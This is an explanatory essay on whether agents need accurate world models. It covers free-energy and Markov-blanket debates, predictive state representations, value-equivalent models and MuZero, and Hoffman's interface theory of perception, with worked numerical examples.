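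Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give the observer an explicit role in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The observer assigns to each internal state of the agent a set of environmental states that the agent "believes" are possible. This assignment must be consistent. When the agent acts, senses something and changes its internal state, the new state's set must include every environmental state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the sensation. They prove that a consistent assignment exists for any agent that can keep itself and its environment within acceptable bounds.

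The proof applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue. They hold that the observer chooses the interpretation, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. If we can credit a doorstop with beliefs, we learn almost nothing about an animal by showing that we can credit it with beliefs too. We learn more if the attributed belief changes with the evidence and the agent's internal state has to change with it.

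### The free energy principle

The most ambitious argument of this kind in biology is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It holds that any system that maintains itself against its surroundings can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. For an observation o and a hidden cause h, the quantity is

F = D[q(h) ‖ p(h | o)] − log p(o).

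Here p stands for the probabilities in the generative model. The distribution q(h) is the belief about the cause that an observer reads from the system's internal state. D measures how far q is from p(h | o), the belief that follows from the generative model and the observation. It is zero only when the two are the same. The last term, −log p(o), is the surprisal, which is larger for less probable observations. Since D is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal.

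Suppose the needle is low, which has a probability of 0.32. Using natural logarithms, the surprisal is 1.14. If q gives low and high pressure equal chances, D is 0.47 and the free energy is 1.61. In perception, as the principle describes it, q moves to the correct 89% for low pressure, which reduces D to zero and the free energy to 1.14.

Action can also lower free energy, by changing the observation. A high reading has a surprisal of only 0.39, so an agent whose model omits its own hand as a cause of the reading could reduce its free energy by pushing the needle up, with no effect on the weather. A low F therefore means that belief and observation fit the generative model, but the model may still have the wrong causes.

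In the biological applications, an unsurprising state is one typical of the kind of organism being described. A fish out of water is in a very surprising state, and it will soon die unless it gets back in.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, explain how a physical system comes to look as if it holds beliefs. They divide the world into the system's internal states, the external states, and the "blanket" states through which the two influence each other. For example, we can treat the receptors of a bacterium swimming towards sugar as its blanket. Each state of the receptors corresponds to an average level of some chemical inside the cell and an average concentration of sugar outside. If we pair these averages, we can read the chemical's level as an estimate of the sugar concentration.

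Ramstead and colleagues say that the system doesn't have to literally perform inference, and that nothing in it has to encode the generative model. They also point out that the boundary is symmetrical, so by the same reasoning the environment models the organism, and the sugary water holds estimates of the bacterium. They accept this result, which shows that they use "model" in a weak sense.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston says that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence open to several interpretations. He compares it with treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, which describes its movement exactly at the scale that interests an astronomer. But the comparison doesn't settle whether brains have models. The moon really has a position and a velocity, whereas people disagree about whether a neuron or a bacterium has beliefs, and an exact description of how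 it moves can leave that question open.

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology. In his view, it follows from the definition of a thing that keeps itself intact, so it can't imply that any particular organism learns about its surroundings. A simple creature that evolved in a uniform environment might learn nothing, and the principle would still apply to it. A commenter said that even a rock "learns", because its temperature is an inference about the air's temperature.

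The same commenter argued that active inference, the theory of how agents minimise free energy through perception and action, is far from a tautology. Byrnes doesn't object to such claims about particular systems. He thinks the human cortex does predict its sensory inputs and correct itself when its predictions are wrong, and he considers this a substantive hypothesis.

Byrnes also compares a thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The supercomputer produces a signal designed to match a different, later signal. Its signal can be wrong before anyone acts on it, so we can ask whether it is accurate. The thermostat has no such signal, although one can say that it "predicts" a steady temperature and makes the prediction come true.

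### Arguments about free-energy models

In *Living models or life modelled?*, the philosopher van Es argues that researchers have confused the models scientists use with the models organisms supposedly use. He is an instrumentalist about scientists' models and denies that organisms implement models of this kind. He argues that if minimising free energy were enough for having a model, far too many things would count as modellers. He also argues that an organism's internal states merely covary with its surroundings, which does not amount to representing them.

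Both points count against inferring a model from covariation alone. A barometer needle, for example, covaries with air pressure without having a model of it. But neither point rules out models in organisms, because a stricter test could exclude rocks and still admit some brains. Van Es also says that the mechanisms in organisms came before the social practices that shaped scientific modelling. That is a good reason not to expect a brain to contain anything like a scientist's equations, but an animal could still have an internal mechanism for working out what would happen if it jumped.

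Pisano (2023), in *An Instrumentalist Take on the Models of the Free-Energy Principle*, argues for instrumentalism on different grounds. He thinks researchers intend their free-energy models to be isomorphic to their targets, meaning that the model's parts and relations match the target's exactly. Scientists' simplifications and choices make such a match very unlikely, and if a model is meant to match exactly but doesn't, it fails to represent its target at all. Pisano therefore recommends judging the models by how well they predict and explain. He leaves open whether organisms have generative models of their own.

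The demand for an exact match seems too strict. A chart that leaves out one rock is still a chart of that coast, and a psychologist who overlooks one of a sailor's beliefs may be right about the others. The argument's stronger point is that a scientist's choices affect which model comes out. If several models fit the sailor's behaviour equally well, a good fit doesn't show which one the sailor uses, and Savage's theorem doesn't show this either.

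Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson (2022), in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, accuse instrumentalists of the "literalist fallacy", which is adopting instrumentalism because the properties of a free-energy model don't literally match those of the real system. Realists have always allowed for simplified models. Physicists, for example, learn about real slopes by studying frictionless planes, and expect to add the friction back later. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat variational free energy the same way, as an abstract quantity that stands in for a surprisal nobody can compute.

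They are right that simplification alone doesn't justify instrumentalism. They claim only that realism remains possible, and they establish that. The comparison with friction also suggests what further evidence a realist would need. When physicists add friction, they get a better account of the same sliding block. Similarly, the realist reading would gain support if neuroscientists added detail to a free-energy model and still found something in the brain that served as an estimate of a hidden cause, and would lose support if they found only a set of reflexes in its place.

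Kirchhoff and colleagues also quote the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argues that a brain literally does approximate inference if its states are close to those that computing the exact answer would produce. But a sailor who has memorised the right responses also ends up in the right states, so Hohwy's criterion can establish that the answers are nearly right but not how they were produced.

#### Boundaries

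The dispute about Markov blankets concerns where the agent ends and its environment begins. In Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables, the Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it. Someone who knows the air pressure learns nothing more about a barometer's needle from hearing whether there was a storm, so the pressure is the needle's Markov blanket. The pressure is also the storm's Markov blanket, but it isn't a surface around either of them.

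Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools of this kind, from "Friston blankets", which researchers treat as real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't justify treating blankets as real boundaries. The weather example supports their argument, and so does the fact that a modeller could easily draw a blanket round a brain, a whole sailor, or a sailor and boat together.

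Kirchhoff and colleagues reply that scientists have a third option: using the formalism to describe a real boundary indirectly. Scientists who do this need biological evidence that the boundary, such as a cell membrane, lies where they say it does. *Nothing but a useful tool?* (Colombo, 2022) sketches replies for those who take the blankets to be real. It also argues that instrumentalism about blankets is more interesting and contentious than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest. One reason to agree is that claims of usefulness also need evidence. Byrnes asks what would happen if a thermostat's spring became sticky, or if two thermostats controlled one heater. He expects engineers to answer more easily by thinking about ordinary feedback than by treating the thermostat as a predictor.

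#### Maps and territories

To reify a model is to treat one of its features as a thing in the world. A scientist might find that an equation with a term for "estimated pressure" fits a sailor's choices, and conclude that the sailor estimates pressure. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, guards against this by separating a model's mathematical structure from the interpretation that scientists give it. Gomez-Marin (2022) warns more bluntly that metaphors turned into mathematical models "can become mindless metaphysics".

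Ramstead and colleagues consider the charge itself a fallacy when critics make it against the free energy principle. They first argue that the principle involves two maps. The scientist's map describes a part of the territory that itself behaves as if it were a map. A scientist can keep the two apart, which answers anyone who thinks that the principle's users must be confused. But a scientist who does so may still be wrong that the second map exists, because something can behave as if it were a map without being one.

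Their other argument relies on the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller chooses the most spread-out probabilities that agree with what is known. They claim that free-energy models are equivalent to models built in this way, and are therefore the best possible given our knowledge. But that knowledge can leave the causes undetermined. In the barometer example, if the modeller knows how often each combination of needle and storm occurs, maximum entropy returns those four frequencies, which fit "needles cause storms" as well as they fit the truth. Ramstead and colleagues themselves say that describing a particular system is mostly a matter of choosing the generative model, and an optimal method can't make up for a cause that the modeller left out of it.

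### Two kinds of instrumentalism

"Instrumentalism" can refer to two views in these arguments, and someone can accept either without the other. The first is that the scientist's model, with its free-energy equations, is a tool for predicting what organisms do, not a description of what goes on inside them. The second is that the organism's own model need not match the causes outside the organism.

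A psychologist might perfectly describe the belief of a sailor who thinks that a barometer's needle causes storms. The psychologist's model of the sailor would then be literally true, even though the sailor's model of the weather is false. Another psychologist might fit a convenient equation to the behavior of a sailor who understands air pressure, without claiming anything about the sailor's mind. The equation would be only an instrument, although this sailor's own model is causally accurate.

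This helps explain why the participants often talk past one another. Kirchhoff and colleagues defend realism about scientists' models, yet they agree with van Es that the generative model is a scientific construct that captures real statistical relations. If they are right, we may have a true account of how an animal and its surroundings fit together, but we haven't yet identified anything inside the animal whose accuracy we could check. Other researchers think brains do have generative models, but expect those models to serve action more than accurate description.

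Intervening on the agent would give better evidence that the model belongs to it. Suppose experimenters could change the part of the sailor's brain that seems to store the forecast, while leaving the sailor's eyes and the barometer alone. If that part does store a forecast, changing it to predict bad weather should make the sailor keep both boats in harbour, bring in the washing and check the moorings. If the sailor has only a rule about the harbour, the sailor might still keep the boats in but would leave the washing out.

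## Finding the least a model needs for a fixed task

Once we know that an agent has a model, we can ask how much the model must contain. A sailor deciding whether to leave harbour doesn't need to know the temperature of the sea floor. Including it would make the sailor's model more complete but no more useful, and sometimes a more complete model is less useful.

### When a more accurate model is worse

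The LessWrong post *More accurate models can be worse* describes a hungry tourist with a map of restaurants and sights. A villain swaps the map for a long book that lists who lives at every address. The tourist can't use the book to find a restaurant, even though it contains far more information about the city and a machine-learning system trained on it might well predict facts about the city better than one trained on the map.

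A more accurate model doesn't necessarily help, even on average over many possible goals. Suppose a villain locks a tourist in a room where entering the wrong password sets off a killing machine, and offers a library about the machine in exchange for the tourist's book. The tourist accepts, then learns that the password was in the book. Almost any goal requires getting out alive, so the library is worse for nearly every goal despite containing more information.

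A commenter objected that we can measure a model's accuracy only by choosing questions and counting its right answers, and that the natural questions are the ones the agent asks when deciding what to do. By that measure, the tourist's map was the more accurate model. The post's author replied that engineers usually score a model on a fixed body of data and then have an agent plan with it. The argument therefore applies to models of limited capacity whose makers chose the wrong questions, since a perfect model of the city would include the restaurants, the residents and the password.

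Another commenter gave a real example from databases. Before running a query, a database program uses statistics about the data to estimate how much work each of several methods would take, and picks the one that would take the least. Engineers usually fix a bad choice by adding more detailed statistics, but occasionally the extra detail leads the program to choose a worse method.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

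The most cautious way to simplify a model is to drop the hidden causes and keep every prediction. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "press the button, look, and see the light on". The prediction for a test is the probability that the agent gets those observations in order if it takes those actions in order. An agent with the right prediction for every test would know everything that its actions and senses could reveal.

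There are infinitely many tests, but the agent doesn't have to store a prediction for each. It can store predictions for a few core tests, chosen so that it can work out all the others from them. This short list is the agent's predictive state. In the linear version, the probability of any test t after a history h is a weighted sum of the core predictions p₁, p₂ and so on:

P(t | h) = m₁p₁(h) + m₂p₂(h) + … + mₖpₖ(h)

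The weights m depend on the test but not on the history. When the agent takes action a and observes o, it updates its prediction for core test i:

new pᵢ = P(a, o, then test i | h) / P(a, o | h)

The fraction's numerator and denominator are both predictions for tests, so the agent can compute each as a weighted sum of its old core predictions, without using hidden states.

Consider a device that stores one hidden bit, either 0 or 1. The agent can look or press. Looking leaves the bit alone and shows a light that matches it 90% of the time (on for 1, off for 0). Pressing flips the bit and shows nothing. Let b be the agent's belief that the bit is 1. The chance p that the light will be on at the next look is

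p = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

Pressing changes b to 1 − b, so the chance of a light changes from p to 0.1 + 0.8(1 − b) = 0.9 − 0.8b = 1 − p. An agent that stores only p can therefore account for a press by replacing p with 1 − p, without representing the bit.

To see what happens after a look, take "look, light on" and "look, light off" as the core tests, with predictions p and 1 − p. The chance of seeing the light on twice in a row is 0.81b + 0.01(1 − b). Rewritten in terms of the core predictions, this is 0.91p − 0.09(1 − p), or simply p − 0.09. When the agent sees the light on, it divides by the chance of that observation:

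new p = (p − 0.09) / p

If p = 0.5 and the agent sees the light on, p rises to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. An agent that tracks the bit raises its belief from 0.5 to 0.9 and gets the same answer, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If either agent then presses, the chance of a light falls to 0.18.

Belief and prediction carry the same information here, because anyone who knows how the device works can convert one into the other using b = (p − 0.1) / 0.8. The agent no longer represents the hidden bit explicitly, but the number it stores is still a rescaled belief about the bit. This equivalence fails if the light matches the bit only 50% of the time, because p is then 0.5 whatever the bit is. The predictive state then contains no information about the bit, and the agent predicts its observations just as well without it.

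Littman and colleagues prove that any environment described by a model with finitely many hidden states can also be described by a linear predictive state, with no more core tests than the smallest such model has hidden states. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2004) explain the number of core tests with an infinite table that has a row for every history and a column for every test. The agent needs as many core tests as the table's rank, which is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is two for the one-bit device.

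Singh and colleagues also point to a system of rank three that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. Predictive states can describe such systems because their weights can be negative, like the −0.09 above, while a hidden-state model uses probabilities, which can't be negative. A realist who wanted the agent to list the system's hidden states would need an infinite list, although three predictions are enough to describe the system.

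A predictive state has to get some interventions right, as does any model that is right about every action the agent can take. Here the agent must know that pressing reverses the chance of a light, but it doesn't need to know what would happen if someone opened the case and set the bit by hand.

### Values in place of observations

An agent with a single task may not even need to predict its observations. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to maximise its total future reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy.

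Planning programs often calculate values with the Bellman update. They start with any guess v about how good each state is, and replace the guess for state s with

(T v)(s) = the average of r + γ v(s′)

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the average is over the actions the policy might choose and the states they might lead to. If a program repeats the update often enough, the guesses converge on the policy's true values.

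*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions. The models may differ in every other way. Enlarging either set can only rule out models, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model is left.

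Suppose a robot earns a point for reaching its charger, in a room where a television shows either news or sport. Each minute the television changes channel with probability 0.1. The robot's next position has a value of 0.9 whichever channel is on. If a model assigns probability q to news, the average value of the next state is 0.9q + 0.9(1 − q), which is 0.9 for every q. The model can therefore give the television any behaviour, or leave it out.

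*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. It requires a model only to give each policy the right final value, not to match every step of the calculation. Even when this requirement covers every policy, many false models meet it, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in reality. One such model, of a four-room maze, let the agent move diagonally, which the real maze doesn't allow. Its errors balanced out, so it still gave every policy the right value.

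The robot's model fails when its owner changes the reward. Suppose the robot now gains a point for pressing a button if news is on a minute later, and loses a point if sport is on. If it presses during the news, its expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and if it presses during sport, its expected loss is 0.8. A model without the television makes the same forecast in both cases, so the robot can't time its presses. A model in which the channel changes every minute was adequate for finding the charger, but it would be even worse here because the robot would press only during sport.

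#### Comparison with maximum-likelihood models

Engineers usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the one that gives the highest probability to the transitions in the data. Grimm and colleagues (2020) give a small example where this leads to the wrong choice. An agent earns a point each time it reaches or stays in a home state. At home it chooses between actions A and B, each of which may keep it there or send it left or right. From either side, it always returns home on the next step. The agent's model is too simple to be exact because it must give staying home and going right the same probability.

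| Chance of home / left / right | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Model fitted for value equivalence | 0.5 / 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |

Only the chance of staying home affects the agent's total reward. The value-equivalence method gets that chance as close to 0.6 as the restriction allows, so the agent correctly picks A. With the maximum-likelihood model, it picks B. Over the long run, always choosing A earns about 71 points per 100 steps, and always choosing B earns about 63. Yet the value-equivalence model is badly wrong about where A leads. It predicts that A never moves the agent left, when it does so 40% of the time, and that A moves the agent right half the time, when it never does.

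Grimm and colleagues then ran larger comparisons in Four Rooms, a 68-state maze where the agent has to reach a corner, and Catch, a 250-state game where it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. They collected a million transitions from an agent acting at random, fitted both kinds of model with limited capacity, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The models fitted for value equivalence led to better policies in every comparison, especially when capacity was tightest.

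This comparison favoured value equivalence, because the researchers had calculated the functions v from the real environment, and the maximum-likelihood models were trained without that information. In further experiments, they used only functions that the agent could represent, including random neural networks in a task where a cart balances a pole. Value equivalence again performed much better. But this advantage depends on the model having limited capacity, because with enough capacity and data, maximum likelihood would find the true model, which gives the right values for any task.

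### What MuZero learned

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known success of this approach, before Grimm and colleagues had worked out the theory. MuZero converts a board position or a video-game screen into an internal state, then computes a new one for each move it considers. From each internal state it predicts the reward, the value and the moves that a search would favour. Training makes these predictions match actual play and the results of earlier searches, up to five steps ahead. The internal states don't have to match the game's real states or contain enough information to redraw the board.

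MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero planned with the actual rules and MuZero learned its own model. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier system, R2D2, which doesn't use a model, scored 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. Grimm and colleagues (2021) showed, for a simplified version of MuZero and under an assumption about its errors, that reducing its training error brings its model closer to value equivalence for its current policy.

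In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero generally did not learn a value-equivalent model. They trained dozens of MuZero agents on three tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout) and compared each model's predicted rewards with the real ones. The predictions were accurate one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew with every further step, even for the policy the agent was following. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agent rarely took. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents adopted later.

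MuZero normally searches mainly among moves its policy network recommends. He et al. gave every move equal weight instead, and had the search estimate outcomes from the model alone. Planning then failed completely in Breakout and the spacecraft task. The recommendations seem to have kept the search close to familiar play, where the model was most accurate.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder that redraws the board or screen from an internal state. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the redrawn boards were good a few moves ahead but blurred by move 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred sooner or disappeared.

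One Gomoku search included a stone placed on an occupied point. It also continued after Black had won, and White went on to complete a row of five, but the predicted value still favoured Black. The model broke the rules without harming the plan, since the search already had the right winner. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten imaginary moves past the end of a game.

Other errors partly cancelled out because MuZero averages the values of many imagined positions. But averaging has limits. When Guei and colleagues gave MuZero thousands of simulations per move, its scores fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, while longer searches kept improving its play in Go and Gomoku.

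The decoder may have made MuZero store more detail. But *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations made the model more faithful and left its performance relatively unchanged, so the extra fidelity was mostly unnecessary for the scores in those tasks. Ordinary MuZero seems to have learned a rough model of each game that worked well for play similar to its own, but didn't capture the full rules and wasn't fully value equivalent.

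### Models built for action

Some proponents of active inference go further and argue that organisms can succeed with models that misdescribe the world. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, hold that an agent's generative model should describe the links between actions and sensations that matter for the agent's behaviour. Such a model might treat a curved relationship as a straight line. It can also contain the agent's goals as expectations, which may be false until the agent acts to make them true, as a thermostat does with its "predicted" temperature.

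Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, tested the idea with a simulated bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. It could sense whether the concentration was rising or falling, and keep swimming or tumble into a random new direction. It had to learn what these actions would do.

Tschantz and colleagues compared bacteria that acted for different reasons. Those that acted only to gain information learned accurate and comprehensive models, but much of what they learned was irrelevant to finding the source. Those that acted only to reach the source learned more relevant models, but could settle too early on a bad one. Active inference combined the two motives and produced simple models that supported successful behaviour despite their inaccuracies.

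A false model can work here if it leads to the same choices as an accurate one would, which is also why wrong storm probabilities did no harm to the sailor with the 50% threshold. If a tumble has a 50% chance of turning the bacterium towards the source, a model that puts the chance at 90% still makes it tumble when the concentration is falling and swim on when it is rising. The error would matter if tumbling used so much energy that it was worthwhile only with at least a 60% chance of success.

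Tschantz and colleagues say that the inaccuracy can even help. The best reason to think so is that experience is limited, and a bacterium that uses less of it on irrelevant details can learn its task sooner. But this is an advantage of learning selectively, and it doesn't show that a false belief is better than a true one that takes the same amount of experience to learn.

*An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* makes a related point using free energy, which is the sum of a penalty for inaccuracy and a penalty for complexity. Complexity is how far the agent's beliefs move from their starting point. When the sailor sees a low needle and correctly infers an 89% chance of low pressure, the free energy is 1.14, with about 0.37 from inaccuracy and 0.77 from complexity. The paper defines an adaptive model as one that minimises free energy, so the most accurate model need not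 be the most adaptive. But this follows from the definition and doesn't show whether animals with simpler models leave more offspring, which defenders of interface theory need to show.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted robots to rely on models as little as possible. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that can look again doesn't need to store a copy of what it saw. Brooks built robots from simple layers of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that linked sensors to motors without a central map. Baltieri and Buckley cite him as a critic of the idea that an agent must sense, build a model and plan before it acts.

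Brooks's advice works well for facts that a robot can check in time. But a robot can't observe the result of an action before taking it. A robot at the top of a staircase can sense the drop, but not that driving forward would damage it. It needs either a model that predicts the fall or a built-in rule to stop at edges, written by a designer who predicted the fall.

### Using a model for something else

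All these methods save effort by giving up some uses of a more faithful model. Suppose someone replaces the light on the one-bit device with one that matches the bit 99% of the time. An agent that believes there is a 90% chance that the bit is 1 can keep that belief, change one number in its model, and correctly expect the light to be on with probability 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.892. An agent that stores only the prediction 0.82 and the rules for updating it has no separate number for the light's reliability, so it must either learn new rules or find out about the bit.

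Similarly, the tournament organisers could change Gomoku so that play continued after the first row of five and the player with the most rows won. MuZero's imprecise predictions about positions after a win, which did no harm under the old rules, would then make it lose games. The simulated bacterium's model had learned mainly about getting closer to the chemical, so it would be of little use if the chemical became poisonous and the bacterium had to find the quickest way out.

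A narrow model is a good choice for an agent whose task is fixed, especially if the agent has little memory or experience. It becomes a worse choice with each new task, since the agent has to learn what the model left out. For example, the robot's owner can't get it to watch for the news just by changing its reward, because the robot must first learn how the television behaves.

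## Checking whether evolution favours useful perception over true perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection has given animals, including humans, perceptions that are useful but not true. His interface theory of perception compares what we see to a computer's desktop. A blue icon lets someone open a file, although the file isn't blue, and the icon is useful partly because it hides the computer's circuits. Hoffman thinks physical objects, and even space and time, are icons of this kind. If he is right, animals already have the sort of world model that an instrumentalist recommends.

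Hoffman and his colleagues call a perception veridical if it preserves the structure of the thing perceived. For a quantity, this mostly means preserving order. If an animal sees small amounts of water as red and large amounts as green, every red amount is smaller than every green one, so its perception is veridical, though coarse. If it sees both very small and very large amounts as red, and medium amounts as green, its perception does not preserve order.

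### A frog with two percepts

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose salt has four equally common levels, from 1 (fresh) to 4 (very salty), and laying eggs at these levels brings payoffs of 0, 10, 10 and 0. The frog sees every pool as either red or green, and must choose between two pools picked at random.

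If levels 2 and 3 look green and levels 1 and 4 look red, the frog should choose a green pool whenever there is one. Both pools are red a quarter of the time, so the frog earns 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 on average. If instead the two saltier levels look green and the two fresher ones look red, each colour covers one good level and one bad one, so the colours don't help the frog choose and it earns 5 on average.

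A frog that preserves order can do better by dividing the levels unevenly. If only level 1 looks red, a green pool is worth 20/3 on average. At least one pool is green 15 times in 16, so the frog earns an average of 6.25, which is still less than 7.5.

Now suppose the frog is hunting prey that lives in salty water, with payoffs of 0, 0, 10 and 10. The results for the two even groupings reverse. The last column of the table adds a third goal, fly larvae that live in fresh water:

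| Levels that look alike | Eggs (0, 10, 10, 0) | Salty-water prey (0, 0, 10, 10) | Fresh-water larvae (10, 10, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| None (four percepts) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A frog that only lays eggs should group the levels by payoff, as Hoffman predicts. It gains nothing from seeing all four levels, and would do worse if seeing them took extra energy. Its perception is the animal counterpart of a value-equivalent model, which also ignores differences that don't affect value.

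### The early simulations

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) simulated agents competing for three territories, each containing between 1 and 100 units of a resource. "Truth" agents saw the exact amounts. "Simple" agents saw only red or green, depending on whether the amount was above a fixed threshold. Seeing less takes less time, so the simple agent chose first. Both lost energy for each bit of information they took in. The simple agents drove the truth agents to extinction under most of the settings tried.

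But the simple agents preserved order too, so this contest shows only that coarse perception can beat detailed perception when perceiving detail takes more resources. A later contest tested the interface theory more directly. The payoff followed a bell curve that peaked at 50 units. Truth agents competed with two kinds of agent that saw only three colours. "Critical realists" saw colours that followed the order of the amounts, while "interface" agents saw low and high amounts with similar payoffs as the same colour.

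The truth agents won when nothing was deducted from payoffs for information. Against a truth agent, another truth agent earned 63.4 on average, an interface agent 60.8 and a critical realist 58.1. The interface agents took over once the deduction for the truth agents' information exceeded about 4.3% of their payoff. With 30 resources in each territory, a deduction of 0.5% was enough. The critical realists died out in these contests whenever interface agents were present. A difference in deductions can't explain this, because both kinds saw three colours.

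Mark and colleagues concluded that selection *can* drive true perceptions to extinction, but said explicitly that it doesn't always. Hoffman later made a stronger claim in *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016), that veridical perceptions are never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. Part of this follows from how Mark and colleagues define interface strategies. Their definition is broad enough to include the veridical strategies, and the best member of a set can't be worse than the best member of its subset. It remains to be shown how often the best strategy preserves order anyway, as it does for the frog hunting in salty water.

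The rules for choosing can also put veridical agents at a disadvantage. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), rebuilt another of Hoffman's models using bananas that ripen from green through yellow to black and are most nutritious in the middle. An agent sees each of three bananas as one of four colours and must take the one whose colour ranks highest. The best order-preserving agent earns 0.48 out of 1, and the best interface agent 0.67. But the order-preserving agent has to rank black bananas above yellow ones. If it could prefer a middle band covering 30% of the range, it would find a banana in that band 66% of the time. Such bananas are worth 0.86 on average, so it would earn at least 0.56. *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, from the Psychonomic Society, similarly objects that Hoffman's simulations confuse what an organism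 sees with what it does.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues use a proof instead of simulations. They compare two ways of choosing between territories that an animal perceives imperfectly. Both start with the same percepts, the same knowledge of how common each state of the world is, and the same payoffs. The payoff f(w) of a state w can be any non-negative number, and need not steadily increase or decrease with any quantity.

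An animal using the truth strategy takes each percept x and finds the state most likely to have caused it. It then chooses the percept whose most likely state has the highest payoff. An animal using the fitness-only strategy averages over all the states that could have caused the percept:

F(x) = Σ P(w | x) × f(w)

It chooses the percept with the highest F(x).

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods:

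| Food | How common | Chance it causes percept A | Chance it causes percept B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Given percept A, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Given percept B, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The truth strategy therefore treats A as food 2, with a payoff of 4, and B as food 3, with a payoff of 3, and chooses A. The average payoffs are

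F(A) = (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5

F(B) = (1 × 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 6.6

so the fitness-only strategy chooses B and does better.

The theorem covers all possible payoffs and state frequencies. If there are n percepts, the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is 78% for 10 percepts and 98% for 100. One strategy strictly dominates the other if it does at least as well as the other against either kind of opponent and better against at least one, which is enough for it to take over a very large population.

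In the proof, the fitness-only animal picks the percept with the highest average payoff, so the truth animal's favourite can't have a higher average. The fitness-only strategy can therefore fail to dominate only if both animals have the same favourite. In the paper's 2017 draft, Prakash and colleagues estimate how often this happens by dividing the n possible matches by the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of percepts, which gives 2/(n − 1).

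The first part is sound but unsurprising, since no animal can get a higher average payoff than one that maximises it. The percentage is more doubtful, because it is calculated as if every pair of favourites were equally likely, although both depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. In a finite world where each percept had only one possible cause, the two strategies would always agree, no matter how many percepts there were.

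### What the winner has to know

Critics also object that the fitness-only strategy relies on facts about the world. To calculate that B is worth 6.6, the animal needs to know that B indicates a 20% chance of food 1. The truth animal works out the same probabilities, then ignores all but the largest. So the fitness-only animal, which wins, uses more of the information from its senses.

A sailor could lose in the same way. When the sailor's two barometers disagree, the chance of a storm is 31%, and the fragile boat is worth taking out only if that chance is below 30%. Under the truth strategy, the sailor would treat calm weather as certain and take the boat. That would be a mistake in using a probability, and it gives no reason to think the sailor would do better with a false belief about the weather.

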